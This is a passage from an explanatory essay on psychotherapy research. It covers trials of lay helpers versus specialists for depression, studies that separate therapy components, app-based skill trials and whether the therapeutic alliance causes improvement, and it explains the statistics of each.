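Newer trials test *task-sharing*, in which programs train and supervise lay helpers to deliver treatments that specialists usually give. These trials avoid some of the early comparisons' weaknesses. They enroll hundreds of people, and a few give lay helpers and specialists the same manual and set a noninferiority margin.

### The same treatment from two kinds of helper

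The most direct test is probably SUMMIT, a North American trial that Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025) report in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*. They recruited 1,230 people in and around Toronto, Chicago and Chapel Hill who were pregnant or had recently given birth. All had scored at least 10 on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a specialist or a nonspecialist, and to video calls or in-person meetings. Everyone could have six to eight weekly sessions of behavioral activation.

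The specialists were psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers with at least five years' experience giving therapy. The nonspecialists were nurses, midwives and doulas (who support women through birth) with no mental health training. They fit the definition of lay helpers, but nurses and midwives are licensed and answer to boards for their ordinary work. SUMMIT therefore tested whether a helper needs a mental health credential, but it did not test help from people with no professional standing.

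Clients started with an average score of 15.8 on a 30-point scale. Three months later, the specialists' clients averaged 8.91 and the nonspecialists' clients 9.27, which is 0.36 points worse. The researchers had decided to tolerate a shortfall of 10% of the specialists' average, or 0.89 points. The upper confidence limit for the shortfall was 0.86, so the nonspecialists met this standard by 0.03 points.

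### How much the narrow pass matters

The result was so close that the conclusion depends on choices about which reasonable statisticians disagree. When Singla, Meltzer-Brody and colleagues (2021) set out their plans in *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, they expected clients to end with lower scores, so 10% came to only 0.79 points. They also planned a stricter confidence level because the trial would test two hypotheses, the second of which was about video calls. The final analysis dropped this correction and used a one-sided 95% limit. It also did not account for the therapist effect, although 67 helpers had treated all the clients.

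The table shows how the result changes with each choice. The first three rows use published figures, and the last two are rough calculations from them.

| How the test is run | Largest plausible shortfall | Margin | Noninferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.86 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Adjusted for starting scores and other differences between clients | 0.77 | 0.89 | Yes |
| With the margin expected at the planning stage | 0.86 | 0.79 | No |
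| With a one-sided 97.5% limit | about 0.96 | 0.89 | No |
| Allowing for clients who shared a helper | about 0.93 | 0.89 | No |

None of this changes the practical conclusion much, because the margin was already strict. Singla and colleagues report that other psychotherapy trials typically allow a shortfall of 24% to 60%, and they estimate that the smallest change that matters to patients is about 4 points (plausible range 1.4 to 6.5). Every limit in the table is below that range. The observed difference corresponds to an effect size of only about 0.07.

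A more worrying comparison is with the benefit of the treatment itself, which SUMMIT could not measure directly because it had no untreated group. Clients who attended at least one session ended about 2 points better than those who attended none, but the two groups may have differed in many other ways. *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Richards, Ekers and colleagues, 2016) provides a better estimate. It took from earlier trials an advantage over controls of 0.7 standard deviations, which would be about 3.5 points on SUMMIT's scale. The nonspecialists would then have lost about a tenth of the benefit on the best estimate, and about a quarter at the published limit.

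The nonspecialists also did not do significantly worse with clients who started with severe symptoms, though there were fewer of these clients, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Most participants had university degrees, so the result may not hold for everyone.

### Alliance, fidelity and preference

Clients rated their working alliance at 4.20 out of 5 with nonspecialists and 4.12 with specialists, and they were about equally satisfied with both. Yet before treatment, 61% had said they preferred a specialist, fewer than 2% had said they preferred a nonspecialist, and the rest had no preference.

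People's preferences evidently did not stop them from forming a good relationship with a nurse. But the researchers had every helper introduce themselves only as a "SUMMIT treatment provider" to reduce the influence of these preferences. If Wampold is right that clients improve partly because they believe in their therapist's expertise, a nurse who introduces herself as a nurse might do slightly worse. SUMMIT is therefore better evidence about the training behind a credential than about the effect of displaying one.

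Independent raters who listened to a sample of recorded sessions gave the nonspecialists higher fidelity scores. Singla and colleagues suggest this was because the nonspecialists received more structured supervision and were learning their first therapy, whereas the specialists had years of habits to set aside.

Fidelity to the manual did not predict how depressed or anxious clients were at three months. This counts against a standard that checks adherence to a manual, but it is limited evidence against the techniques themselves, because every helper had passed a competence test and those who fell short on particular items during the trial received more training. Small differences in fidelity may not matter among helpers who all follow the manual fairly well, even if ignoring the manual would matter.

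### Suicidal thoughts and other safety data

By three months, the researchers had recorded 18 serious adverse events, including six fetal or infant deaths, and two other adverse events. An independent board attributed none of them to the trial, and their frequency did not differ significantly between the two kinds of helper.

In *Behavioral Activation for Perinatal Suicide Ideation*, Kaliush, Molina and colleagues looked more closely at the 1,117 participants who had attended at least one session and answered the weekly questionnaire. Almost a quarter reported thoughts of harming themselves at some point during treatment. These thoughts became less common as treatment went on, whichever kind of helper the client saw. There was no untreated group, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to the therapy. The comparison between helpers was also imprecise, with a confidence interval for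 the odds ratio of 0.35 to 1.80.

This is still useful evidence that nurses and midwives can work with clients who have suicidal thoughts, but they did so within a protocol. Clients answered a questionnaire item about self-harm every week, and if they gave any answer other than "never", the helper asked a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts, intent and plans. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal intent, psychosis or mania, and it was too small to measure rare harm.

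### Trials that changed more than the helper

Richards and colleagues ran COBRA, a British trial of 440 adults with major depression. Half received behavioral activation from junior mental health workers, who were graduates trained to support self-help but not to give therapy. The other half received cognitive behavioral therapy from accredited therapists. Everyone could have up to 20 sessions.

A year later, both groups averaged 8.4 on the PHQ-9, down from between 17 and 18. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 1.5 points, within the margin of 1.9 points in either direction. The researchers had set this margin at half of behavioral activation's usual advantage over controls. It was looser than SUMMIT's, but the interval stayed inside it by about 0.4 points. About two-thirds of each group recovered. The junior workers' treatment cost about a fifth less to provide.

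COBRA varied both the helper and the therapy, so it cannot show that the helper's training made no difference. If behavioral activation works slightly better than cognitive therapy, and junior workers are slightly less effective than qualified therapists, the two differences would cancel out. The professionals had also qualified in cognitive therapy only 22 months before, on average, while the junior workers had 18 months' experience in mental health. A health service can still reasonably conclude that the cheaper combination of helper and therapy is as good, which is what the trial was designed to test.

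Three people in the behavioral activation group and eight in the cognitive therapy group overdosed or harmed themselves. The researchers judged that none of these events was related to treatment, and the numbers are too small to show that either kind of helper was safer.

A trial in rural Pakistan divided the work of delivering therapy between a person and an app. Rahman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers*, assigned 70 village clusters to one of two versions of the Thinking Healthy Programme, which WHO recommends for depression around childbirth. In one version, community health workers delivered the programme in the usual way. In the other, local mothers with no background in health care delivered it with a tablet app. Animated characters in the app explained the cognitive and behavioral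 techniques through stories, which left the peers free to listen, sympathize and help with practical problems.

The trial enrolled 980 women with a current depressive episode. Among those assessed three months after the birth, 92.3% of the peer group and 83.5% of the health worker group no longer met the criteria for depression. Peer delivery was therefore superior at three months, not just noninferior, but the gap had mostly closed by six months (92.0% against 89.7%).

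Neither group saw a licensed therapist, so the trial cannot show how peers compare with professionals. It also cannot show whether the app or the peers made the difference, because only the peers had the app. The trial is relevant here mainly because the peers did not need to know the techniques well enough to teach them unaided. The app explained the techniques while a neighbor provided the relationship, and this worked at least as well as one health worker doing both. The researchers thought the human contact was essential, but they could not test this because no group used the app alone.

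### Lay care compared with usual care

Many more trials have compared lay treatment with the care people would otherwise receive. Patel, Weobong and colleagues (2017), in *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment*, studied 495 adults with moderately severe to severe depression at public clinics in Goa, India. All of them received enhanced usual care, in which the clinic told the patient and the doctor the depression screening result and gave the doctor treatment guidelines. Half also received six to eight sessions of behavioral activation from lay counselors. SUMMIT's designers later adapted part of their manual from this program.

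After three months, 64% of the patients who saw a counselor had a PHQ-9 score below 10, compared with 39% of the others. On a longer depression questionnaire, the difference was about half a standard deviation, a medium effect. Suicidal thoughts or attempts were about 40% less common in the counseling group. Weobong, Weiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* that the benefit lasted to 12 months.

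In Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench programme, lay health workers, many of them grandmothers, talk with patients on wooden benches outside clinics. They teach problem-solving therapy, in which the patient lists their problems, picks one and works out a practical step. The lay workers trained for eight days in the pilot reported in *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011). *The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) set out the plan for a trial in 24 clinics in Harare. In the results, published in 2016, about 14% of the patients offered the bench still had symptoms of depression six months after joining the trial, compared with about 50% of those who received enhanced usual care.

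Reviews that pool such trials reach similar conclusions. Karyotaki and colleagues (2022) combined the individual records of 4,145 people in 11 trials from low- and middle-income countries. According to Rahman and colleagues, people who received task-shared treatment improved more than controls and were more likely to recover. A 2021 Cochrane review of care by primary health workers and other nonspecialists in such countries also found promising benefits for depression and anxiety. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms among women* covers 11 trials on depression around childbirth, with 4,809 participants in total. Most of these trials found a significant reduction in symptoms.

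These trials are strong evidence that trained and supervised lay helpers can relieve depression. They do not show whether lay helpers match professionals, because they did not compare the two. A lay counselor in Goa who beats usual care by d = 0.5 might be as effective as a psychologist in the same clinic, or only half as effective.

Comparing the Goa result with a trial of psychologists in London or Boston would not show whether lay helpers do as well as professionals. Tong, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychotherapy for adult depression in low- and middle-income countries*, note that earlier reviews found larger effects in non-Western trials than in Western ones, for reasons that remain unclear. Lay helpers might therefore look better than professionals because researchers tested them in places where psychotherapy trials tend to produce larger effects. Usual care also varies between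 places, and patients who would otherwise receive almost no care have more to gain from treatment.

Beating usual care also does not show how much the techniques contributed, because the control patients in Goa did not get comparable hours of attention. Neither question may matter much to a health ministry with few psychologists, since the realistic alternative to a lay counselor is often no treatment.

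### What surrounded the lay helpers

Nobody in these trials simply handed a manual to a volunteer. The table lists the main supports in four of them.

| | SUMMIT | COBRA | Healthy Activity Program | Pakistani peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | Nurses, midwives, doulas | Junior mental health workers | Lay counselors | Local mothers |
| Training | 4 days, then an 8-week internship | 5 days | 3 weeks, then a 6-month internship | Training supported by technology |
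| Competence check | Role-plays and rated sessions | Assessment after training | Role-plays and rated sessions | Repeated competency ratings |
| Supervision | Regular meetings with an expert, and monthly rating of recordings | An hour every two weeks with an experienced therapist | Weekly peer groups that rated recordings, and individual meetings twice a month | Remote, passed down from a specialist |
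| People excluded | Those with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or substance misuse | Those with acute suicidality, psychosis, bipolar disorder or addiction | Those needing urgent medical attention | Those needing inpatient care |

All four programs used a structured treatment that specialists had developed or adapted. They could also refer people who needed more care. The Goa counselors could refer patients to a specialist if the patients did not improve, and SUMMIT's training covered when to refer a client.

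SUMMIT screened its nonspecialists both before and after training. To enter training, they had to do well in an interview and a role-play with a mock patient. Afterward, they had to pass a written test and another role-play, treat one or two practice clients, and pass a further assessment. The specialists also had to show competence in the treatment before taking part, but the planners chose them for training by location, availability, interest and good professional standing, without an audition. If Ruth were the retired teacher, she might have been one of several applicants, and the trial would have measured only those who passed.

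### Unnecessary, or moved elsewhere?

These results can be read as showing that a helper does not need a mental health credential to treat depression. The nonspecialists in SUMMIT learned the treatment in days, without their colleagues' years of graduate study, yet they formed equally good relationships with patients and got nearly identical results. A trial of this size would have detected a large effect of having a degree on average benefit.

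On the other reading, credentials still matter, but in the people around the helper. Specialists wrote the manuals, chose the helpers, listened to their recordings and decided which clients were too ill to take part. In SUMMIT, nonspecialists had regular supervision from an expert clinician, while specialists mostly met with peers and contacted the expert as needed. The trial therefore compared closely supervised nonspecialists with fairly independent specialists, and the supervision may have provided expertise that the nonspecialists lacked.

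COBRA is some evidence against that explanation, because the junior workers kept up with the same number of days of training and the same hours of supervision as the other group. But they could consult an experienced therapist every two weeks, and they delivered a simpler treatment.

Experience outside trials gives the second reading more support. Rahman and colleagues report that attempts to expand the original Thinking Healthy Programme through Pakistan's community health workers had serious problems. The workers had too many other duties, and the quality of training, delivery and supervision suffered. The researchers say that a recognized organization must employ or oversee even the peers who use the app, and that a certified professional must supervise the program. Rose, McBain and colleagues (2021) also note in *Evaluating clinical outcomes of routinely delivered task-shared care for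 depression* that task-sharing has larger effects in research studies than in ordinary care. Weaker supervision could explain this, but so could sicker patients, busier clinics and missed sessions.

On both readings, someone without a mental health license can treat ordinary depression well if qualified people select, train and supervise them. These trials' results on average benefit give little reason to distinguish, as California's SB 903 did, between a supervised master's student and a supervised retired teacher.

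The disagreement matters when a program considers removing the supervisor. If the credential is unnecessary, experienced lay helpers could work alone, but if it has moved to the supervisor, the program would lose the professional knowledge on which the good results depended. A chatbot maker who cites SUMMIT as proof that licenses do not matter faces the same question, and would also need to say who reviews the system's sessions, who screens out people it cannot help, and who takes over when a user is in danger.

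### Varying the supervision

A trial could separate the two readings by varying the type of helper and the supervision independently. Researchers would assign each client to one of four groups: professionals with structured supervision, professionals without it, lay helpers with it and lay helpers without it. All the helpers would use the same manual.

Suppose that with supervision, both kinds of helper bring their clients down to an average of 9 points on SUMMIT's scale. If the credential is unnecessary, both should still do about equally well without supervision. If supervisors were supplying the expertise that a credential represents, the lay helpers' clients might end at 11 points without supervision while the professionals' clients stayed near 9. A trial would have to measure how much more removing supervision worsened outcomes for the lay helpers' clients than for the professionals'.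 Detecting a difference between two differences takes far more clients than a simple comparison does, which is one reason such trials are hard to fund.

It would be unethical to leave a new volunteer alone with a suicidal client, so a trial could keep screening, emergency backup and referral in every group and vary only the coaching in how to deliver the treatment. This would show whether coaching affects average benefit, but would provide little evidence about whether removing the safety arrangements would be dangerous.

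Some experiments have varied supervision, including the early one with college students and schoolchildren that Durlak cited. Bambling, King and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical Supervision*, randomly assigned 127 clients with major depression to therapists who did or did not receive supervision while delivering eight sessions of problem-solving treatment. Clients of the supervised therapists reported a better alliance, improved more and were more likely to stay in treatment. But the alliance was already better in the first session, after the supervised therapists had had a preparation session, so ongoing supervision may not have caused all of the benefit.

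Other work looks for ways to supervise lay helpers with less professional time. In Goa, peer groups took over much of the supervision once the counselors had gained experience. *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies* describes the development of a smartphone app for supervision and quality checks in rural India, where health workers see two to four patients at a time alongside their other duties. If lay helpers do as well with an app and a peer group as with weekly access to an expert, close professional supervision is probably not essential to their results. But peers whom specialists taught to rate sessions still use the specialists' criteria, so even that finding would not show that lay helpers can do without professional knowledge.

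## Whether specific techniques add to what all therapies share

The lay helpers in the task-sharing trials delivered structured treatments, but the trials could not show how much the structure mattered. A friendly hour each week might have helped Dana as much as the plan for Thursday did. SUMMIT's finding that fidelity did not predict outcomes is only weak evidence for that possibility. Researchers have looked for better evidence by comparing whole therapies, by testing the components of a therapy separately, and more recently by testing single techniques delivered through software.

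### The argument from equal results

If techniques account for most of therapy's effect, therapies with very different techniques should produce different results. Luborsky, Singer and Luborsky (1975) gathered the controlled comparisons available at the time and counted wins and ties. Most comparisons were ties, a result the paper described by reviving Rosenzweig's dodo. The method had the same weakness as Durlak's review of lay helpers, because a small study can easily miss a real difference and be counted as a tie.

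Smith and Glass (1977) averaged effect sizes across 375 studies and found that the average treated client ended up better off than about three-quarters of untreated people. Behavioral therapies seemed to work better than the others, but their advantage shrank to 0.07 standard deviations in studies that tested both kinds against the same control group.

Wampold and colleagues (1997) compared only *bona fide* therapies, treatments that a therapist would offer in earnest. The therapist had to have at least a master's degree and meet the client face to face, and the treatment needed some backing, such as a manual or an established theory. Which of two therapies to subtract from the other is arbitrary, so the researchers chose at random whether each difference was positive or negative. If some therapies were truly better, large differences in both directions would have been more common than chance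 alone would produce, but they were not. Even on the assumptions most favorable to real differences, the typical difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

This result supports Wampold's contextual model, but it is no reason to drop techniques, because all the therapies compared offered more than sympathy. Every therapist also had a master's degree, so we can infer little from the result about lay helpers or software.

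Crits-Christoph (1997) objected that many of the therapies being compared were similar, such as two versions of cognitive behavioral therapy. He also thought an average over many conditions could hide important exceptions. Suppose exposure beats other therapies by 0.8 in one condition out of ten, and no therapy has an advantage in the other nine. The average advantage is then 0.08, which looks negligible.

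### Taking cognitive therapy apart

A *dismantling study* compares a full therapy with the same therapy minus one part, while an *additive study* compares a therapy with the same therapy plus one part. Clients in both groups have a therapist and an explanation, and usually the same number of sessions, so any difference between the groups should come from the part that was removed or added.

Neil Jacobson and colleagues (1996) ran the most influential dismantling study. In cognitive therapy for depression, the therapist gets the client active again, teaches them to question gloomy thoughts as they arise, and works on the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts. Jacobson's team randomly assigned about 150 adults with major depression to the first of these components alone, the first two, or all three. The three groups improved about equally, and a two-year follow-up found no clear differences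 in relapse. The therapists were experienced in cognitive therapy and expected the complete version to work best, so their expectations cannot explain the similar results.

Readers drew opposite conclusions from Jacobson's trial. Defenders of common factors saw a therapy that worked just as well without two of its supposed active ingredients. Jacobson thought the remaining ingredient, behavioral activation, might explain the benefit. It became a treatment in its own right, which the nurses in SUMMIT and the counselors in Goa later delivered. The trial cannot show which interpretation is right, because every group received activation.

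Reviewers then pooled studies of this kind. Across 27 comparisons, Ahn and Wampold (2001) found that the fuller treatments did no better than the reduced ones. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013) used a much larger set and found that removing a component made no significant difference, but adding one brought a small gain of 0.14 by the end of treatment and 0.28 at follow-up. Flückiger and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the data with a different method and could not reproduce the gain at follow-up.

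### How many people such a study needs

A single component can only contribute part of a therapy's effect, so a study of one has to be able to detect small differences. The number of people it needs is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For d = 0.2, a trial needs about 393 people per group, and an effect half that size would require four times as many.

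| People per group | Smallest effect the study would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.78 | 11% |
| 50 (about the size of Jacobson's groups) | 0.56 | 17% |
| 393 | 0.20 | 80% |

Cuijpers and colleagues (2019) found 16 component studies of therapy for adult depression, with 22 comparisons between a fuller and a reduced treatment. The average group had 26 people. In 13 of the comparisons, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference larger than one standard deviation, which is more than most whole therapies achieve over a good control. Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest benefit that matters to depressed patients at 0.24 standard deviations, and only one trial was nearly large enough to detect that. In that trial, Berking and colleagues (2013) added training in managing emotions to cognitive behavioral therapy for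 hospital patients, and those who received the training improved more than those who did not. Berking had also written the training manual, so an independent team should repeat the study.

When Cuijpers and colleagues pooled all the comparisons, the fuller treatments did better, with an effect size of 0.21 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.39). That is about as much as one could expect a useful component to add. Three of the studies made the comparison Jacobson lacked by removing activation from cognitive behavioral therapy and keeping the work on thoughts. Clients did worse without activation, with an effect size of 0.46, though the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.91. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias, and the pooled figure averages 15 different components. The reviewers concluded that nobody yet knows whether specific components work or whether shared factors explain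 everything.

I think the dismantling studies for depression are too weak a test to show whether specific techniques add anything. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* points out that better studies remain scarce because most trials still compare a whole treatment package with little or no treatment.

### Conditions in which one therapy beats another

Tolin (2010) pooled 26 trials that compared cognitive behavioral therapy with another therapy. Cognitive behavioral therapy did better than psychodynamic therapy, which explores the conflicts and relationships behind a person's symptoms, but not better than interpersonal or supportive therapy. The advantage appeared only for anxiety and depression. It was larger in trials where the researchers favored cognitive behavioral therapy, though some of the advantage remained after Tolin adjusted for this. Baardseth and colleagues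 (2013) disputed the finding for anxiety and found no advantage when they selected trials by different rules.

Marcus and colleagues (2014) repeated Wampold's analysis with newer studies and separated the primary outcome, usually the problem that brought the client to therapy, from secondary ones such as general wellbeing. Therapies did about equally well on secondary outcomes but differed somewhat on primary outcomes, with cognitive behavioral therapy slightly ahead. We would expect this pattern if a good relationship improves all outcomes a little and a technique mainly improves the problem it targets.

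Obsessive-compulsive disorder is probably the clearest exception to the finding that different therapies work equally well. A man who fears that he has left the stove on goes back to check, feels relief, and soon has to check again. In *exposure and response prevention*, the therapist has him leave the house and stay away until the fear fades by itself. Simpson, Foa and colleagues (2008) studied 108 adults whose medication had not helped enough. They gave some of them this treatment and the others the same number of sessions of stress management. Symptoms fell by at least a quarter in 74% of the exposure group and 22% of the stress management group.

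Those who hold that all therapies work equally well can fairly reply that stress management is not a serious treatment for this disorder, so no bona fide therapy lost in the trial. But if a therapy counts as serious only when it makes people face their fears without the ritual, then the technique matters.

Poulsen, Lunn and colleagues (2014) compared two treatments that therapists offer in earnest, for 70 people with bulimia in Copenhagen. One group had weekly psychoanalytic therapy for two years, and the other had 20 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy over five months, aimed directly at their eating. After five months, 42% of the cognitive behavioral group had stopped bingeing and purging, compared with 6% of the psychoanalytic group. After two years, the figures were 44% and 15%. The trial was small, but members of the research team had developed the psychoanalytic therapy, so their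 loyalties would have favored it. The psychoanalytic group also spent far more hours with a therapist, so time in a caring relationship cannot account for the better results of cognitive behavioral therapy.

Comparisons with supportive listening are hard to interpret because the treatments may also differ in common factors. King, Boswell and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Common and Unique Techniques in the Early Treatment Phase*, studied recordings of 40 people in treatment for generalized anxiety disorder (persistent and excessive worry). Each double session began with cognitive behavioral therapy, and in half of the cases supportive listening followed. Observers saw more common-factor behavior, such as giving hope and working as a team, in the cognitive behavioral part, although the same three therapists delivered both.

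The study's design created some of that gap, because the listening manual forbade direction while the rating scale gave credit for helping clients solve their problems. Even so, a therapy that outperforms supportive listening may do so partly because it builds more hope and teamwork. The same evidence suggests that techniques and common factors depend on each other, since it is hard to give Dana hope without offering her something to try.

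### A technique that can do harm

If a technique can do harm, then techniques make a difference. In the 1980s and 1990s, many hospitals and emergency services offered *single-session debriefing* to people who had just been through an accident or disaster. A trained helper asked them to describe what had happened and how they had felt, and told them which reactions to expect.

Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned burn patients to a debriefing or to no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefing group had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefing group had worse burns to begin with, which may explain some of the difference. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed road accident victims for three years. Among those most distressed at the start, people who were debriefed were still distressed at the end, while those who weren't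 had mostly recovered. A Cochrane review by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevents post-traumatic stress disorder, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

Nobody has established why debriefing might do harm. Going over the event so soon may strengthen the memory, or the warnings may teach people to expect symptoms. The control groups had no session, so the trials cannot strictly separate the effects of the procedure from those of meeting with a helper. But sympathy is an unlikely cause of any harm, and people often said they had found the debriefing helpful. A satisfaction survey or a rating of the helper's warmth would therefore have missed the problem, which researchers found only when they used a control group and followed people over time.

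### Software as a test

A self-help program has no real relationship with its user. If a relationship were necessary, such programs should fail.

Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues (2021), in *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression*, combined 76 trials with about 18,000 participants. They recorded which of 17 components, from behavioral activation to reminder emails, each program or control condition contained, and estimated by subtraction what each component added. For example, if programs with activation and problem solving lower depression by 4 points more than a control, and otherwise similar programs with problem solving alone lower it by 2 points more, then activation adds about 2 points, even if no trial compared the two kinds of program.

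Behavioral activation improved PHQ-9 scores by an estimated 1.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.9. Relaxation seemed to worsen them by 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.3). There was little evidence that teaching people to question their thoughts helped. Nonspecific effects seemed to help, but these include both the belief that one is receiving treatment and the common factors of therapy, and the data could not separate the two.

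Furukawa and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it is no stronger than that. Designers chose each program's components rather than assigning them at random, so programs with activation may have been better in other ways. Many programs also came with human support. *The process and delivery of CBT for depression in adults*, a similar analysis of 91 studies, found that the therapy worked but could not identify any component responsible.

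An experiment avoids these problems by assigning the components at random. Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues (2025) did this in Japan with the RESiLIENT trial, which they report in *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression*. The main analysis covered 3,936 adults with mild symptoms, averaging 8 on the PHQ-9, in 12 groups of about 328. Nine groups used an app that taught one or two skills over six weeks. The other three were controls:

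- *Delayed treatment*: participants waited six weeks for the app's lessons.
- *Health information*: participants read about exercise, nutrition and dental health.
- *Self-checks*: participants filled in the PHQ-9 every week and received encouraging emails, but had no lessons.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the single-skill groups did on depression after six weeks. The sleep therapy had people keep a sleep diary, limit their time in bed and use the bed only for sleep.

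| Skill taught | Compared with delayed treatment | Compared with health information | Compared with self-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral activation | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Sleep therapy | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Assertiveness | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Questioning thoughts | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Problem solving | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Every skill beat every control, but the size of the effect depended more on the choice of control than on the choice of skill. Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues attributed 0.17 of behavioral activation's 0.63 advantage over delayed treatment to the disadvantage of being on a waiting list, 0.18 to the weekly checks and emails, and 0.28 to the skill itself. In a trial that compared the app only with a waiting list, more than half of the app's apparent benefit would therefore have come from something other than the technique.

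By week 26, the benefit of the checks and emails had disappeared, but the individual skills still had effects of between 0.22 and 0.34, although most people had almost stopped opening the app. People who had learned two skills were now slightly ahead of those who had learned one, by 0.08. Kyoto University announced in 2026 that the app also prevented some cases of major depression over a year.

### Could expectation explain the app's effects?

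Participants knew what their app was teaching them, and they rated their own symptoms. The self-check group had no lessons, so it had no new explanation of low mood and less reason to hope. The 0.28 for behavioral activation therefore includes any benefit from a convincing lesson as well as any from being more active. In Wampold's contextual model, the app lacks the real relationship but keeps the expectations and the healthy actions. A convincing sham app, like those the FDA usually expects, would be a stricter control.

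Self-checks were the hardest control to outperform on depression, but health information was harder to outperform on anxiety, sleep and wellbeing. None of the skills improved wellbeing more than reading about exercise and dental care did. Self-checks may have done better on depression simply because filling in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every week changes how people answer it.

An earlier trial of a similar app gives more support to the skeptics. In *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (2022), every student received an introductory lesson and weekly self-checks. The app then randomly assigned each student one of 32 combinations of five skills. Students improved about equally whether or not their combination included any particular skill. Each comparison had more than 500 students on each side, enough to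 detect an effect size of 0.2.

The two trials can be reconciled. Most students who were not taught behavioral activation had learned another skill, and only one in 16 of them had none, whereas nobody in RESiLIENT's self-check group was taught a skill. Perhaps one credible skill helps, and at first it matters little which one it is or whether a second is added. RESiLIENT's depression figures fit this reading. The gap between the best and worst skills at six weeks was 0.13, about the size of the uncertainty, and groups taught two skills did no better than the group taught behavioral activation alone. Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues present their results as evidence against the dodo bird verdict, but the verdict holds up fairly well for depression.

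In *Digital behavior therapy for insomnia in the general population*, Sakata, Tajika and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,005 RESiLIENT participants who had trouble sleeping. Sleep therapy reduced their insomnia more than behavioral activation did, by 0.26, and the advantage lasted to week 26. The two skills relieved depression equally. A general expectation of feeling better cannot easily explain why one lesson improved sleep more than the other. But people who have spent six weeks on a sleep course expect to sleep better, and this may lead them to report that they do. The researchers also chose this comparison after planning the trial, and they call it exploratory. Still, the advantage is consistent with the theory behind sleep therapy.

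### Where technique matters most

The sleep result agrees with other evidence on insomnia. *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Insomnia* (2024) pooled trials and found that limiting time in bed, using the bed only for sleep and questioning worries about sleep each raised the chance of recovery. General advice on sleep habits added nothing, and relaxation may again have been counterproductive. For phobias, Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues (2008) found that exposure did better than both placebo and other active treatments.

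| Problem | How much the technique seems to matter | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | A great deal | Exposure far ahead of equal time on stress management |
| Phobias | A great deal | Exposure ahead of other active treatments |
| Bulimia | Probably a great deal | A large gap in a small trial, against the researchers' leanings |
| Insomnia | Moderately | Component analysis, and RESiLIENT's exploratory comparison |
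| Depression | Somewhat, but several techniques work about equally well | Component studies, and both app trials |
| Recent trauma | Enough to avoid single-session debriefing | Randomized trials with long follow-up |

Techniques seem to matter most when a specific behavior, such as checking the stove or lying awake in bed for hours, keeps the problem going. Treatment for depression has more possible targets, which may be why taking a walk, solving a problem and sleeping better all help.

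A helper therefore has to know what the problem is before choosing a technique. Dana's week in bed looks like depression, which most credible treatments would have a fair chance of helping. But people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often hide their rituals out of shame, and many are also depressed. If Dana were staying in bed because getting dressed meant two hours of washing, having coffee with her sister on Thursday would not reduce the washing.

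## Whether a good relationship causes improvement

If Dana spends two hours washing every morning, Ruth needs to know that to choose the right technique, and Dana will probably tell her only if she trusts Ruth. Few researchers doubt that relationships matter in this way. The disagreement is over whether a better relationship makes people improve more, as Rogers and Wampold hold, or merely tends to occur alongside improvement.

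Clients who have a better relationship with their therapist do tend to improve more. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients. In most samples, clients rated the working alliance during therapy, on items such as "My therapist and I respect each other", and researchers compared these ratings with outcomes at the end. The average correlation was 0.278, the same as in a 2011 version of the analysis.

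### What a correlation of 0.28 means

A correlation of 0 means that alliance ratings are no help in predicting outcomes, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict outcomes perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in outcomes that goes along with variation in the alliance:

0.278² = 0.077, or about 8%

If a client's alliance is one standard deviation above average, we would expect their outcome to be about 0.28 standard deviations better than average. That is 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 5. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of clients with a below-average alliance.

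The link between alliance and outcome is about as strong in therapy by internet, email, video or phone (0.275 in 23 samples) as in person. It is weaker in the treatment of substance use and eating disorders, at about 0.15. Studies published since 2011 show a slightly weaker link than older ones. Researchers have used 39 different alliance measures, and even the four most popular overlap by less than half, so "the alliance" means somewhat different things in different studies.

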